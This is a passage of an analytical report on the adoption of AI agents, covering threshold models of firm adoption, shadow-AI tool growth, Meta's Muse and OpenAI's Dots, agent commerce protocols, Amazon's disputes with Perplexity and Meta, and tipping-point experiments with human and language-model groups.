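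The size and position of the starting group also mattered. In a network near the tipping point, cascades happened in 15 per cent of runs that began with three adopters, 43 per cent with five and 93 per cent with ten. In a similar set of runs with five starters, cascades happened 47 per cent of the time when the starters were chosen at random, 86 to 88 per cent when they had many connections or linked separate parts of the network, and 16 per cent when they were clustered together.

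Variation in thresholds among firms also affects whether adoption cascades, and a survey of average attitudes would miss it. When all firms had roughly the same threshold, 20 per cent of runs became cascades. When 5 per cent of firms had much lower thresholds and the rest slightly higher ones, keeping the average at 70 per cent, 86 per cent of runs did. Almirall and colleagues then compared changes of equal size and found that lowering everyone's threshold could work even better, so a few eager firms help but are not essential.

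When each firm has four neighbours, the rule often amounts to copying one successful firm, and requiring two examples stopped every cascade. With 20 neighbours, firms typically adopted after seeing about nine successful adopters. Cascades still happened with 50 neighbours but not with 100.

The technology also had to give adopters a large growth advantage. No cascades occurred when adopters grew one and a half to two times as fast as other firms, and at three times they occurred only when luck played a smaller part. Real firms have reported much smaller gains from AI. In the survey by Yotzov and colleagues, 89 per cent of executives reported no effect on productivity over three years, and they expected a gain of 1.4 per cent over the next three. Bonney and colleagues found that firms using AI more widely tended to perform better, but this may be because successful firms have more money to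 spend on it.

The mechanism could apply to agents if they begin to give their users a visible lead, but the averages show little sign of that so far. Even then, a forecaster would need to know which firms watch which others, and none of these surveys measures that. In the main version of the model, firms never give up the technology, so adoption stalls after a failed launch but does not collapse.

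### Unapproved agents inside a company

The other recent threshold model deals specifically with agents and what happens after employees start using them. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) covers software that a company's IT department has not approved. Ordinarily, employees bring in unapproved tools, and the company gradually finds them or people stop using them. The number of such tools levels off once everyone who wants them has them.

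Agents can change this in two ways. They make it very cheap to build a small tool, and some of the tools they build can themselves call a language model and build others. Let *X*(*t*) be the number of unapproved tools in month *t* and *A*(*t*) the number of employees using unapproved agents. Each of these employees creates ρ new tools a month. A share φ of existing tools can build others, and each of those builds σ a month. The company retires a share δ. Then

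*X*(*t* + 1) = (1 − δ + σφ)*X*(*t*) + ρ*A*(*t*).

If σφ is less than δ, the number of tools settles at ρ/(δ − σφ) per employee once everyone uses agents. If σφ is greater than δ, tools reproduce faster than the company retires them, and their number grows exponentially. The table uses Canale and Soulis's illustrative values, ρ = 0.5 and σφ = 0.10. The rows for 5 and 15 per cent are their cases, and the others follow from the same equation.

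| Tools retired each month (δ) | Long-run result |
|---|---|
| 5% | Grows by about 5% a month, doubling every 14 months |
| 11% | Settles at 50 per employee |
| 15% | Settles at 10 per employee |
| 20% | Settles at 5 per employee |

This threshold depends on how two rates compare, much as an epidemic grows when each case infects more than one other person. It is not a critical mass, because whether the tools multiply does not depend on how many there are at the start. A company where 5 per cent of staff use agents could be above the threshold while one where everybody uses them is below it. The model is more useful for thinking about infrastructure than about adoption. If tools accumulate faster than anyone can list them, other systems may come to rely on some of them before anybody decides they should.

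A company can deliberately retire only the tools it knows about. Canale and Soulis cite a software vendor's study in which security teams saw roughly a third of the AI their organisations were using. If a company each month retired 30 per cent of the tools it knew about, but knew about only a third of them, it would retire 10 per cent of all its tools a month, which is the threshold in this example.

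Canale and Soulis say that the parameters are not known and that they don't claim any company is above the threshold. They know of no measurement of σ, the rate at which tools build further tools without a person involved, and only σ makes exponential growth possible. The equation also has no upper limit, although real companies would run out of money and useful tasks. For now, a company could learn more by counting its tools twice, a few months apart, than by estimating the model.

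### Gartner's predictions for 2027 and 2028

Canale and Soulis also cite predictions by the research firm Gartner, as reported by Reuters. Gartner expects companies to cancel more than 40 per cent of their agent projects by the end of 2027. It also expects that by 2028 a third of business software applications will include agents, and that agents will make 15 per cent of day-to-day work decisions autonomously.

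Gartner's cancellation forecast counts projects, while McKinsey's survey counts organisations. A company that starts five agent projects and cancels two is still scaling agents if the other three grow. The share of large organisations scaling agents, now 40 per cent, could therefore keep rising even if Gartner's prediction comes true. The flat 22 per cent share among smaller organisations would be consistent with new projects offsetting cancelled ones, but McKinsey's published results do not count cancellations.

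The prediction about software depends mostly on the companies that sell it. A few large suppliers could add an agent to every product in a single update, and the share of software with agents would pass a third without any customer choosing one. Agents might then become the default in many firms but perhaps be used very little. The Census question would be a poor check on the prediction, since a firm could answer yes because it uses voice recognition, or no because nobody had noticed the new feature.

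Nobody seems to have a baseline for the share of work decisions that AI makes without review, which Gartner forecasts at 15 per cent. The nearest figure is the 1.5 hours a week that executives spend using AI, about 4 per cent of a 40-hour week, and they probably spend most of that time asking a chatbot for help. Whether the forecast comes true will also depend on what counts as a decision, since an agent that sorts 500 e-mails could be making 500 decisions or one.

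## Personal agents and the businesses that must accept them

A firm can start using AI in its own offices without anyone's permission, but a person whose agent books a hotel room needs the hotel's website to let the agent in and a bank to honour the payment. The agent is worth more to its owner when more businesses accept it, but a business has little reason to prepare for agents until enough customers send them. Economists call this a two-sided market. It differs from the fax market because customers and businesses have different costs and reasons to join.

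### How both sides can wait for each other

Rohlfs's $16 telephone service can be turned into a two-sided example. Each shopper would pay somewhere between $0 and $100 a month for an agent that every shop accepted, and proportionally less if only a share *s* of shops did. Each shop would pay between $0 and $100 a month to serve agents if every shopper had one, and proportionally less if only a share *u* did. Both ranges are evenly spread, and taking part costs $16 a month on each side. Then

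*u* = 1 − 0.16/*s* and *s* = 1 − 0.16/*u*.

If no shops accept agents, no shoppers want one, so no shops have a reason to accept them. Adoption can also be stable with 80 per cent of shops accepting agents and 80 per cent of shoppers wanting one. If 25 per cent of shops accept agents, 36 per cent of shoppers want one, which brings in 56 per cent of shops and then 71 per cent of shoppers. If only 19 per cent of shops accept them, about 16 per cent of shoppers want one, which is slightly too few to persuade any shop.

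A company that wants to start such a market can subsidise whichever side is cheaper to attract. The economists Jean-Charles Rochet and Jean Tirole showed in 2003 that the way a platform splits its charges between the two sides affects how much business it gets, even if the total stays the same. In the example, a shopper and a shop pay $32 between them. If the shop pays $30 and the shopper $2, the critical mass falls from 20 per cent of shops to about 3 per cent. Credit card companies do something similar by charging shops a fee and giving customers points.

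Bundling shopping with other tasks also helps adoption, because some people will have an agent anyway to sort their e-mail. If these people are 18 per cent of the population, 11 per cent of shops join, which is too few to attract anyone who wants an agent only for shopping, so adoption stops there. If they are 20 per cent, adoption keeps growing until 84 per cent of people and 81 per cent of shops take part. Adoption can therefore stall even when some shops accept agents.

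A large platform can bring one side of the market in almost at once, for example by switching on agent purchases for every shop that uses its software. An agent can also use a shop's ordinary website as a person would. The shop then accepts agents by default, at no cost, and the start-up problem nearly disappears unless the shop blocks them.

### Muse and Dots: accounts, use and purchases

Meta's personal agent, Muse, browses the web, sends e-mail, books travel and buys things. *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports the chief executive's statement that more than 10 million users in the United States and Canada had set up Muse agents since the launch on 8 September. That is about 2.6 per cent of the two countries' population. The headline refers to people who "used" Muse, but the article's text and the Associated Press story, *Meta Q3 revenue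 tops estimates* (Veiga, 2026), both describe people who set it up.

Several measures of Muse are available, and they count different things:

| Measure | Figure | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Downloads in the first 12 days | 2.8 million | Estimate by Apptopia, a market-research firm |
| Daily users on US mobile devices, day 12 | 642,000 | Apptopia estimate |
| People who prompt Muse at least weekly | Over 3 million | Internal Meta data |
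| People who use Muse in some way weekly | Over 4 million | Internal Meta data |
| Accounts set up by 21 October | Over 10 million | Zuckerberg |
| Share of those accounts in daily use | About a quarter | Zuckerberg |
| Number of purchases | Not published | |

*Muse Just Beat ChatGPT's Launch 3-to-1* (Dominguez, 2026) reports the Apptopia figures, and The Information's *Meta's Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users* reports the weekly ones. A quarter of 10 million is 2.5 million daily users. The weekly figures date from the first weeks, when there were fewer accounts, so dividing 4 million by 10 million would probably understate weekly use.

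A quarter of accounts in daily use after six weeks is a strong start for any app, but six weeks is too short to tell whether that use reflects habit or curiosity. The novelty curve of Alpay and Alpay would look much the same at this stage whether use later held up or fell by half.

Zuckerberg said that shopping was the most common use and that the average purchase was over $200. Meta had to ask its payment processor, Stripe, to raise credit limits in the first week because volumes were higher than expected. Neither fact gives the number of purchases. If a quarter of the accounts made one $200 purchase a month, Muse would handle $500 million a month, roughly half a per cent of American online retail sales. If one account in a hundred did, the total would be $20 million a month.

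*ШІ Muse вже має понад 10 мільйонів користувачів* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, comes closest to a count. It links "more than a quarter" of engaged users to purchases over $200, but the sentence could mean either that more than a quarter of engaged users had bought something or that more than a quarter of the buyers had spent that much. It also quotes Zuckerberg saying that Plaid, which links payment apps to bank accounts, had not seen such activity with its connector on any other service.

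Muse is expensive to run, but people pay for it only if they want more computing or a more advanced model. Meta hopes to cut the running cost more than tenfold and to earn its money by charging shops a fee when Muse helps to complete a sale. In the two-sided example, keeping the shoppers' side almost free and charging the shops is the cheap way to start. Current use therefore shows demand at a subsidised price.

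OpenAI began with the opposite approach, a high price and few users. Its personal agents, called Dots, keep working on standing assignments after the user closes the app. At their launch in September, they were available only to subscribers to ChatGPT Pro, which starts at $100 a month (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the feature needed a lot of computing and that a limited release would help the company learn how people used it (Ortiz, 2026, *Dots opens up*).

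On 2 December OpenAI opened Dots to subscribers of ChatGPT Plus, the $20-a-month subscription, at no extra cost. This is bundling in the sense above. OpenAI seems not to have published a count of Dots users, and a count taken three days after the change would be of little use anyway.

OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* also announces that Dots are on by default in ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for large companies. Nobody outside OpenAI yet knows how many employees at those companies use one.

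Plus and Pro subscribers in the United States can let a Dot buy things through ChatGPT Wallet if they approve each purchase. Ortiz adds that Dots can sign in to websites with a stored password. Both companies have therefore chosen the approach that requires the least from shops, and an agent with the customer's own login can try to buy from any shop that does not block it.

### What the protocols do

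Shops can also accept agents on purpose, through protocols, which are agreed formats for messages between computers. The Agentic AI Foundation's *How does agentic commerce work* lists what a purchase requires. The shop must know which agent is asking, and the payment company needs proof that the customer authorised the purchase. The agent has to pay without seeing the card number, and everyone needs a record in case something goes wrong. According to the foundation, no single protocol yet covers a full purchase across the whole web.

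| Protocol | What it does | Main companies behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Model Context Protocol (MCP) | Lets an agent use another company's tools and data | Anthropic, now under the Agentic AI Foundation |
| Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) | Product search, basket, checkout and orders | Google, Shopify, Etsy, Wayfair, Target, Walmart |
| Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP) | Passes an order and a payment from a chat to a shop | OpenAI, Stripe |
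| Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) | Proves that the customer authorised the purchase | Google |
| Personal Agent Protocol | Lets a customer's agent deal with a business's agent | Meta, with Shopify and Walmart (in development) |

MCP is the most general of these. A company runs a small program, called a server, that describes the actions it offers, such as "check room availability", and what information each one needs. Any agent that supports MCP can read the descriptions and call the actions, so the company does the work once instead of once per agent. MCP itself does not specify who pays or who is liable. *How are AI agents used?* examined 177,000 tools that connect through MCP. This total shows that many developers have prepared for agents, but it does not measure how often agents call the tools.

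UCP, which Google announced in January 2026, covers more of the steps in a sale. In slides on the website of the web standards body W3C, Handa (2026) shows that the shop and the agent first publish profiles of the features they support, then use the ones they share, including ways to pay. PPC Land's *Universal Commerce Protocol could make checkout buttons obsolete* explains that the shop remains the merchant of record, meaning it is the legal seller and is financially liable for the order. Shops keep their existing payment processors, which should lower the cost of joining.

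With ACP, a Stripe token replaces the customer's card, so the agent never handles the card number. Shops also want to control how their brand and checkout look, Stripe's lawyer said in a webinar summarised in Consumer Reports' *Takeaways from “The Race to Standardize Agentic Commerce” Webinar*. AP2 adds a chain of cryptographic signatures that a bank can check. Digital Applied's (2026) guide for retailers treats UCP, ACP and AP2 as layers that a single purchase can combine.

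Two more systems let software pay for software. With x402, a website answers an agent's request with a price, and the agent pays in stablecoins, digital tokens pegged to a currency such as the dollar. The Machine Payments Protocol also accepts cards. veda.ng, a personal website, lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Mastercard, Shopify and DoorDash among the protocol's backers.

About 20 payments companies, including Visa, Mastercard and PayPal, have endorsed UCP, according to TSG's *Google Takes Agentic Retail into Chat*. But the same names recur across these protocols' lists of backers. Shopify supports at least three and Walmart two, while Stripe helped to write ACP and also endorsed a rival. Endorsing several competing standards takes little commitment and reduces the risk of missing the winner, so it would make sense even for a company that expected very few agent purchases. Handa's slides show Amazon's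 name among those around UCP without explaining its role, although Amazon is the best-known opponent of other companies' shopping agents.

### A checkout that shrank

OpenAI's first attempt at in-chat shopping is a reason to be cautious about announced seller numbers. In September 2025 it launched Instant Checkout, which let Americans buy from Etsy sellers without leaving ChatGPT. Cryptopolitan's *OpenAI now allows ChatGPT users purchase items on the chat interface* (2025) reported that more than a million Shopify sellers would join soon. A single agreement between OpenAI and Shopify could add all of them, so the figure would not measure how many sellers had chosen to join.

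According to veda.ng, the company behind one in-chat checkout, probably OpenAI, has scaled it back and moved toward apps. Walmart has built its own app inside ChatGPT, with account linking, its loyalty scheme and its own payments. RetailWire interprets this as an attempt to keep the customer relationship. Shops are therefore still accepting agents, but in a form that gives them more control, and OpenAI has returned to purchases from the shopper's side with Wallet.

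### Amazon's refusal

In November 2025 Amazon sued the AI search company Perplexity to keep an agent out of its store. The agent is an assistant in Perplexity's Comet browser that can shop for the user. According to *Tool or Intruder* (2026), an account of the case by the law firm Ropes & Gray, the assistant takes screenshots of the user's browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions on where to click. Amazon had told Perplexity beforehand that Perplexity's agents were not welcome. Perplexity declined to label the assistant's traffic in a way that would have let Amazon identify and block it.

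Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, which forbids intentional access to a computer without authorisation. A district court granted a temporary ban in March 2026, but the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, lifted it on 4 August. The judges reasoned that the user's own browser contacts Amazon, so the user "accesses" the site and the assistant is only a tool. They wrote that the ban "would impair consumer choice" (quoted in MediaPost, *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban*, 2026).

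Amazon asked the full court to reconsider, but on 10 September the court left the ruling in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026), so Perplexity's assistant can shop on Amazon for now. Rijo (2026) concludes in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* that no statute lets retailers bar traffic from such assistants.

The judges did not go that far. They wrote that they were not establishing "a new legal regime governing agentic AI", and they left Amazon free to enforce its terms of service. Amazon's lawsuit could still go the way of an earlier case that Ropes & Gray point to. In that case hiQ Labs, a company that collected data from public LinkedIn pages, won on the hacking law but later lost on breach of contract, and the case ended with $500,000 in damages and a permanent ban.

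The ruling also may not protect Muse. By 20 September, less than two weeks after Muse's launch, Amazon had blocked it from its shop. Amazon had asked Meta to leave it out of Muse, and TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reports that Meta refused. The court's decision depended on the fact that Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's directly, whereas Muse runs on a virtual computer in Meta's cloud, so its visits to the shop could well count as access by Meta. Nobody seems to have tested this in court. Amazon has so far relied on a technical block, which shows Muse a message that it is not authorised, and there seem to be no reports that Amazon has lifted it.

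Amazon's stated reasons are security, privacy and transparency. It argues that Muse captures customers' login details and does not identify itself. Meta replies that the AI model never sees passwords. Outsiders can't easily tell which company is right. But Amazon also earned $68 billion from advertising in 2025, about a tenth of its revenue, and agents may not look at adverts.

A shop gains by blocking agents if enough of their users then come to its site themselves. For illustration, a shop might earn $4 on the goods in a typical order and $3 from adverts the customer sees on the way. An agent's order would then bring in only $4. If the shop blocks agents, customers who come to the site would bring in $7 each and the rest would buy elsewhere, so blocking pays if more than 57 per cent come. Amazon, which already has most customers' addresses and cards, can expect many to do so. A small seller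 can't, and Goswami (2026), in *Retailers are picking sides on AI shopping agents*, reports that Shopify, whose customers are mostly small sellers, welcomed Muse.

The simple two-sided model leaves out thresholds like the 57 per cent, because in that model more agent users always make a shop keener to accept agents. A dominant shop may at first become more hostile as agents spread, since it has more advertising income to lose. It would accept them only when enough customers had other good places to send their agents.

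People kept signing up for Muse after Amazon, the largest American online shop, blocked it. Muse had 2.8 million downloads at about the time of the block and more than 10 million accounts a month later. Meta's first television advert for Muse ran the same weekend as the block, and many new users may not have known that Amazon had blocked it. Even so, people evidently did not need Amazon to accept the agent before they tried it, which fits a product that they also want for e-mail and calendars.

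### Signs that acceptance sustains itself

For acceptance to sustain itself, shops must join because customers have agents, customers must use agents more because shops accept them, and both must continue after the subsidies end. Account totals don't show whether either effect is happening. Average purchase sizes and raised credit limits describe people who already buy through Muse, and lists of protocol backers describe companies that may not have processed a single order. Susan Li, Meta's finance chief, expects adoption among businesses to be "uneven", with more joining once agents prove safe. Her forecast is plausible, but she has a stake in the outcome.

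Better evidence of adoption by customers would be the share of people who set up Muse in September and still buy through it six months later, and how many purchases each of them makes. For shops, it would be the number that accept agents minus the number that have stopped, and the share of their orders that agents place. A shop that spends its own money on a better connection for agents is stronger evidence than one whose software supplier switched the feature on.

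Comparing shops could show whether users and shops respond to each other, as comparing Indian districts did for mobile wallets. If agents attract shops, shops whose customers already have many agents should join sooner than similar shops whose customers have few. Amazon's block allows a test of the reverse effect, because it came suddenly and users didn't choose it. If acceptance by shops matters to users, people who did most of their shopping on Amazon should have cut back on Muse more than people who shopped elsewhere. Meta could probably run this comparison with data it already holds.

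Meta's planned fee will be a further test, if Meta publishes the results. Shops that accept Muse today pay Meta no commission. If the number that accept it keeps growing after the fee begins, they must be gaining more from the agents' customers than the fee costs them. If many leave, they were accepting Muse because it was free. *Amazon's fight with Meta* (Bishop, 2026) raises the possibility that most shoppers do not want an agent to buy for them, in which case the market would be small even if every shop accepted agents.

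## Tipping experiments with people and with language models

Experimenters can repeat a test on small groups under different conditions, whereas nobody can rerun the autumn of 2026 with more shops blocking Muse. They let a group agree on something arbitrary, such as a name, and then add members who insist on a different one. They repeat this with more or fewer of these members to see how many it takes to change the group's choice. Some attempts fail, which is useful because records of successful technologies mostly leave out failures.

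### Ten groups and a picture of a face

Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, recruited 194 people online and put them into ten groups of 20 to 30. Members of each group were paired at random to play the naming game. Both people in a pair saw the same picture of a face and typed a name for it without seeing the other's answer. Each gained 10 cents if the names matched and lost 10 cents if they didn't. They then saw the name their partner had typed, but not the names the rest of the group was using.

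Every group soon settled on one name, although members earned nothing for group-wide agreement. The researchers then had helpers, posing as ordinary members, enter the same alternative name in every round.

In five groups these helpers made up at most 21 per cent of the members, and by the last round an average of only 6 per cent of the other members were using the new name. In the other five groups the helpers made up 25 to 31 per cent, and most of the other members switched in every group. One pair of groups differed by a single helper, and most of the other members switched only in the group with the extra helper.

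Before they ran the trials, Centola and colleagues (2018) expected a threshold near 25 per cent. Their prediction came from a model, described in the paper's *Supplementary Materials*, in which each person remembers the last 12 names they heard and uses the most common one. They took the figure of 12 from earlier experiments on the same website.

A short calculation gives the model's threshold. Let *C* be the committed share of a large group and *x* the share of everyone else who has switched. The chance that the next name a person hears is the new one is

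*p* = *C* + (1 − *C*)*x*.

Let *x* be the share of uncommitted people who have switched to the new name, and *p* the chance that any name heard is the new one. Let *G*(*p*) be the chance that the new name is the more common one among 12 names heard, with ties settled by a coin toss. Adoption stops changing when *x* = *G*(*p*). When 20 per cent of people are committed to the new name, adoption stops with fewer than 2 per cent of the others converted, and at 24 per cent it stops with about 7 per cent converted. Above 24.2 per cent, it stops only when everybody has switched. Centola and colleagues found the same threshold by simulation.

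If nobody were committed, the new name would need half the group. Committed members lower that share because they keep using the new name however often it fails, so other people keep hearing it. A committed minority of 24 per cent is therefore not equivalent to a critical mass of 24 per cent of ordinary adopters, who would soon give up in this model.

The evidence is narrow because it comes from ten groups, each naming one picture. No group had a minority between 21 and 25 per cent. Groups this small can hardly test that range, since five people in a group of 24 are 21 per cent and six are 25 per cent. The trials lasted about 45 rounds on average, and the model gives a threshold anywhere from 20 to 30 per cent for small groups over so short a time. Centola and colleagues say that 25 per cent is not a universal value.

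### When one option becomes better

The two names were equally good, whereas a new technology usually has advantages and disadvantages. *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments* (Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler, 2020) studied a choice between unequal options with 1,020 students in 54 groups, most of them with 20 members. Random pairs chose between blue and green. At first blue paid everyone more, and every group settled on it. Then members' payoffs changed one by one to favor green, until the whole group would have gained by switching.

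A pair whose colours didn't match paid a penalty that grew with the number of people choosing the other colour. The first people to leave blue therefore paid the most. There were no planted members, so a switch could start only if a participant accepted that penalty.

Let *b* be the extra reward for green, *p* the largest possible penalty and *q* the share of the group choosing green. Someone who picks green meets a blue partner with probability 1 − *q*. If the penalty is proportional to the number on the other side, the expected cost of choosing green is *p*(1 − *q*)², and the expected cost of choosing blue is *pq*². Green is better once *b* exceeds the difference, *p*(1 − 2*q*), so the group's tipping threshold is

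*q* = 0.5 − 0.5*b*/*p*.

The threshold falls from 43 to 30 per cent as the benefit rises from 14 to 40 per cent of the largest penalty.

People switch before this point if they think their example will lead others to switch sooner. Allowing for this, Andreoni and colleagues predicted that groups would abandon blue if the threshold was below about 35 per cent and keep it if the threshold was higher.

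| Condition (six groups each) | Threshold (%) | Groups that switched to green |
|---|---|---|
| Basic version | 43 | 0 |
| Larger benefit | 30 | 6 |
| Smaller penalty | 23 | 5 |
| Members set the penalty themselves | 40 on average | 1 |
| Poll of which colour members prefer | 43 | 5 |
| Information about preferences in other groups | 43 | 4 |
| Smaller groups | 43 | 3 |
| Reward for the earliest switchers | 43 | 3 |
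| Faster news of others' choices | 43 | 1 |

The model correctly predicted the outcome for 23 of the 24 groups in the first four rows. Half of those groups switched, so predicting the same outcome every time would have been right for 12. The result slightly overstates the model's accuracy because the researchers fitted people's expectations to the results, but a version fitted to half the conditions still predicted the others well. The model also correctly predicted the outcome for all ten of Centola's groups. The 35 per cent cut-off is less certain because no condition had a fixed threshold between 30 and 43 per cent.

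The lower rows are less encouraging for a forecaster, because 16 of the 30 groups switched even though all 30 had a threshold of 43 per cent. A poll made members expect others to switch without changing the benefit or the penalty. Surveys of firms could have a similar effect, so a widely read forecast that most companies will soon use agents might help bring that about.

Andreoni and colleagues set the benefit and the penalty themselves, so they knew both exactly. Anyone forecasting the adoption of AI agents would have to estimate them, and the values may well differ from firm to firm.

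### Groups made entirely of language models

Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, replaced the people with copies of a language model. Baronchelli had also worked on the 2018 experiment. Most groups had 24 agents. In each interaction, two agents each picked a letter, and both earned 100 points if the letters matched or lost 50 if they didn't. The prompt listed an agent's last few interactions but didn't mention that the agent belonged to a group.

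Groups built from each of the four models agreed on one of ten letters, usually within 15 rounds. For the tipping test, the researchers reduced the choice to two letters, Q and M, started every agent on the same one, and added committed agents that always played the other. The table gives the number of committed agents needed to overturn each letter.

| Model | Group size | To overturn M | To overturn Q |
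|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 48 | 6 (12.5%) | 1 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama 2 70B | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

Groups running Llama 3.1 switched from Q to M without any committed agents, so Q was never a stable convention for them. In a Llama 2 group, two-thirds of the agents had to be committed before the rest gave up M, so the committed agents were a majority. The 2 per cent figure is weak evidence because it comes from a single committed agent in a group of 48, tested in three runs, with agents that remembered three interactions instead of five.

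The differences come largely from a preference for M that appeared only once agents interacted. With no history, Llama 3 agents chose M slightly less often than Q, yet all 40 groups settled on M. Llama 3.1 agents had no clear initial preference either. They usually kept a letter that had just matched their partner's and switched after a mismatch, but after two mismatches in a row they leaned towards M. Surveying single agents would not have revealed this preference, just as polling people beforehand would not have predicted the riot in Granovetter's example.

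All four models date from 2023 or 2024. Two studies from 2026 cover more models, although none of those models is from 2026 either.

Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, ran a naming game with 24 agents on twelve openly available models and tried minorities of 10 to 40 per cent. For seven models, the smallest minority that usually won was 20, 30 or 40 per cent. Two models kept their convention at every minority size tried, two never formed one, and one did not reach the tipping test. The results are all multiples of ten, so a model with a true threshold of 24 per cent would probably have been recorded at 30. The study shows that the models differ a great deal, but it can't show whether any of them closely matches people.

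Bin Tareaf also doubts that the agents negotiate as people do. Copies of one model tend to prefer the same names from the start, so they can agree with little discussion. When each agent saw the list of names in its own random order, seven of eight models still reached agreement every time, but took 1.5 to 2.5 times as long. Small changes to the prompt also affected the results. Describing the agent's character in a table instead of a sentence stopped the model Phi-3 from forming conventions at all.

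Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, simulated far larger groups. They reused records from *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) of how four models choose between two words after every possible history of five interactions. Replaying these records instead of calling the model each time made groups of 10,000 agents practical. The next table gives the median result across eleven pairs of words, such as "he" and "she", when any agent can meet any other.

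| Model | To overturn the favoured word (%) | To overturn the other word (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 17 | 10 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24 | 0.2 |
| Phi-4 | 29 | 26 |
| QwQ-32B | 44 | 23 |

Again, the favoured word was harder to overturn for every model, and some Llama groups abandoned the starting word on their own. The imbalance is therefore not just a result of using two particular letters or small groups. But Llama 3.1 groups needed a minority of 42 per cent to overturn M and only 24 per cent in the typical word pair, so a threshold measured for one model applies only to the choice tested.

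### Why the estimates range so widely

Estimates from other methods vary just as widely. Theoretical models put the critical mass between 10 and 40 per cent. Flint Ashery and colleagues cite field studies that suggest 30 to 40 per cent for conventions about women in corporate leadership, and others in which minorities as small as 0.3 per cent set off changes in language or social habits.

The disagreement arises partly because the models use different rules for how people choose. In the standard mathematical model of the naming game, a speaker says a random name from those it knows. If the listener also knows that name, both forget all the others. Otherwise, the listener adds it to its list. A name heard once therefore counts as much as one used a hundred times, and a committed minority of 10 per cent is enough to take over. In Centola's model, people instead use the most common of the last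 12 names they heard, so an occasional stubborn partner has little effect. The minority needed grows with memory length, reaching about 40 per cent when people remember 100 names.

Shymanski, Springer and Sen (2026), in *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping*, varied several of these conditions in one simulation. Ordinary agents stay put on a network and copy what most of their neighbours do, counting the current step and a few past ones. Committed agents can swap places with a neighbour, so they gradually meet more of the population. Without movement, the threshold was between 28 and 40 per cent, depending on the network. When committed agents moved in a tenth or a quarter of steps, it fell to between 8 and 19 per cent. Shymanski and colleagues write that even slight movement cuts the threshold tenfold, but the largest fall in these figures is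 by a factor of about four and a half.

The threshold also depends on how it is defined. Shymanski and colleagues put it where half of all agents, including the committed ones, use the new convention. If 38 per cent are committed, only about a fifth of the others need to switch. Centola's test required more than half of the others to switch, so the same simulated groups would have a higher threshold under that definition.

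Time had almost as strong an effect as movement. The longer the simulation ran, the smaller the minority that could win, and Shymanski and colleagues conclude that the threshold can get arbitrarily close to zero given enough time. This may help explain the gap between field and laboratory estimates, since a social movement can work for decades and an online game lasts less than an hour. The result, however, assumes a minority that never tires or runs out of money, and ordinary agents with no preference between the two conventions.

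The threshold also depends on where the committed minority sits in the network. Passaro and colleagues placed committed agents in a network where a few agents have many contacts and about half have only four or five. The median threshold was 3 per cent when the committed agents were the best connected, 16 per cent when they were scattered at random and 35 per cent when they were the least connected. For every model they tested, the threshold was lowest when the committed agents were the best connected.

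A very low field estimate is therefore compatible with the 25 per cent found in the laboratory if the few people who set off the change were prominent or had years to persuade others. Most field studies can't test this, because they record who took part but not whom each participant influenced. It is also hard to know whether the minority caused the change or was the first to respond to something that would have changed everyone's mind anyway.

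### From names to technology

In the naming experiments, participants pay nothing to match a name, and it doesn't matter which name wins. The threshold for adopting AI agents also depends on an agent's price, whether it does useful work for someone whose colleagues don't use one, and the risk that it makes expensive mistakes.

Centola and colleagues simulated the effect of usefulness by making the new name worth twice as much as the old one, and the minority needed fell from about 24 per cent to less than 10. By the calculation used earlier, it would be about 3 per cent if the new name were worth four times as much. In Andreoni's formula the threshold reaches zero when the benefit equals the largest penalty, since people then switch without waiting for anyone. A programmer who finds that a coding agent saves two hours a day is probably in that position, so the 25 per cent result would be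 a poor guide to how many programmers have to adopt before the rest follow.

The penalty can work the other way. Suppose a firm lets an agent place orders, but its largest supplier accepts orders only from people. However good the agent is, the firm loses most of the benefit until the supplier changes. The naming game also leaves out costs such as retraining staff or rebuilding an accounting system, since players can change names every round for free. Centola and colleagues also modelled people who liked the old name twice as much as the new one, and found that a large enough minority could still overturn the old name. But a preference applies in every round, whereas a firm pays the cost of switching once, before it knows how the others will choose.

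Players must also pick one option per round, whereas a firm can use an agent for invoices and people for contracts, and a shop can accept agents and human customers on the same day. Being able to use both makes adoption easier to start, because a firm that tries agents keeps its old partners. It also makes full adoption less likely, because much of the pressure to switch comes from the penalty for not matching others. Everyone in a group could end up using both, an outcome that a game with one answer per round cannot produce.

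The naming game is a closer model for the protocols that agents and shops use to exchange messages. A shop may care little whether an order arrives by UCP or ACP, as long as its customers' agents use the same one. The best-connected players would be companies such as Google, Shopify and Stripe. But a large shop can support several protocols at once, so a stubborn minority puts less pressure on it than on a player who must type one name.

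A committed minority is also rarer in business than in a laboratory. Helpers in the experiment used the new name regardless of what happened, whereas most firms would drop an agent that lost them money. The nearest equivalent is a company with enough cash to support its own standard for years, or an employer that orders staff to use agents. A minority can also be committed to the old way; Amazon, for example, has refused Muse while millions of people set it up. The experiments described here included nobody committed to keeping the established convention.

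The experiments are still useful. In the figures for GitHub projects or electric cars, a steep curve could come from imitation or from better products and higher petrol prices. In Centola's groups, the prices, the picture and the rules stayed the same, and only the size of the minority differed. The groups with minorities of 21 per cent or less went back to the old name. A critical-mass claim needs evidence of this kind of reversal, which market data hardly ever provide, so the ten groups are good evidence that such thresholds exist.

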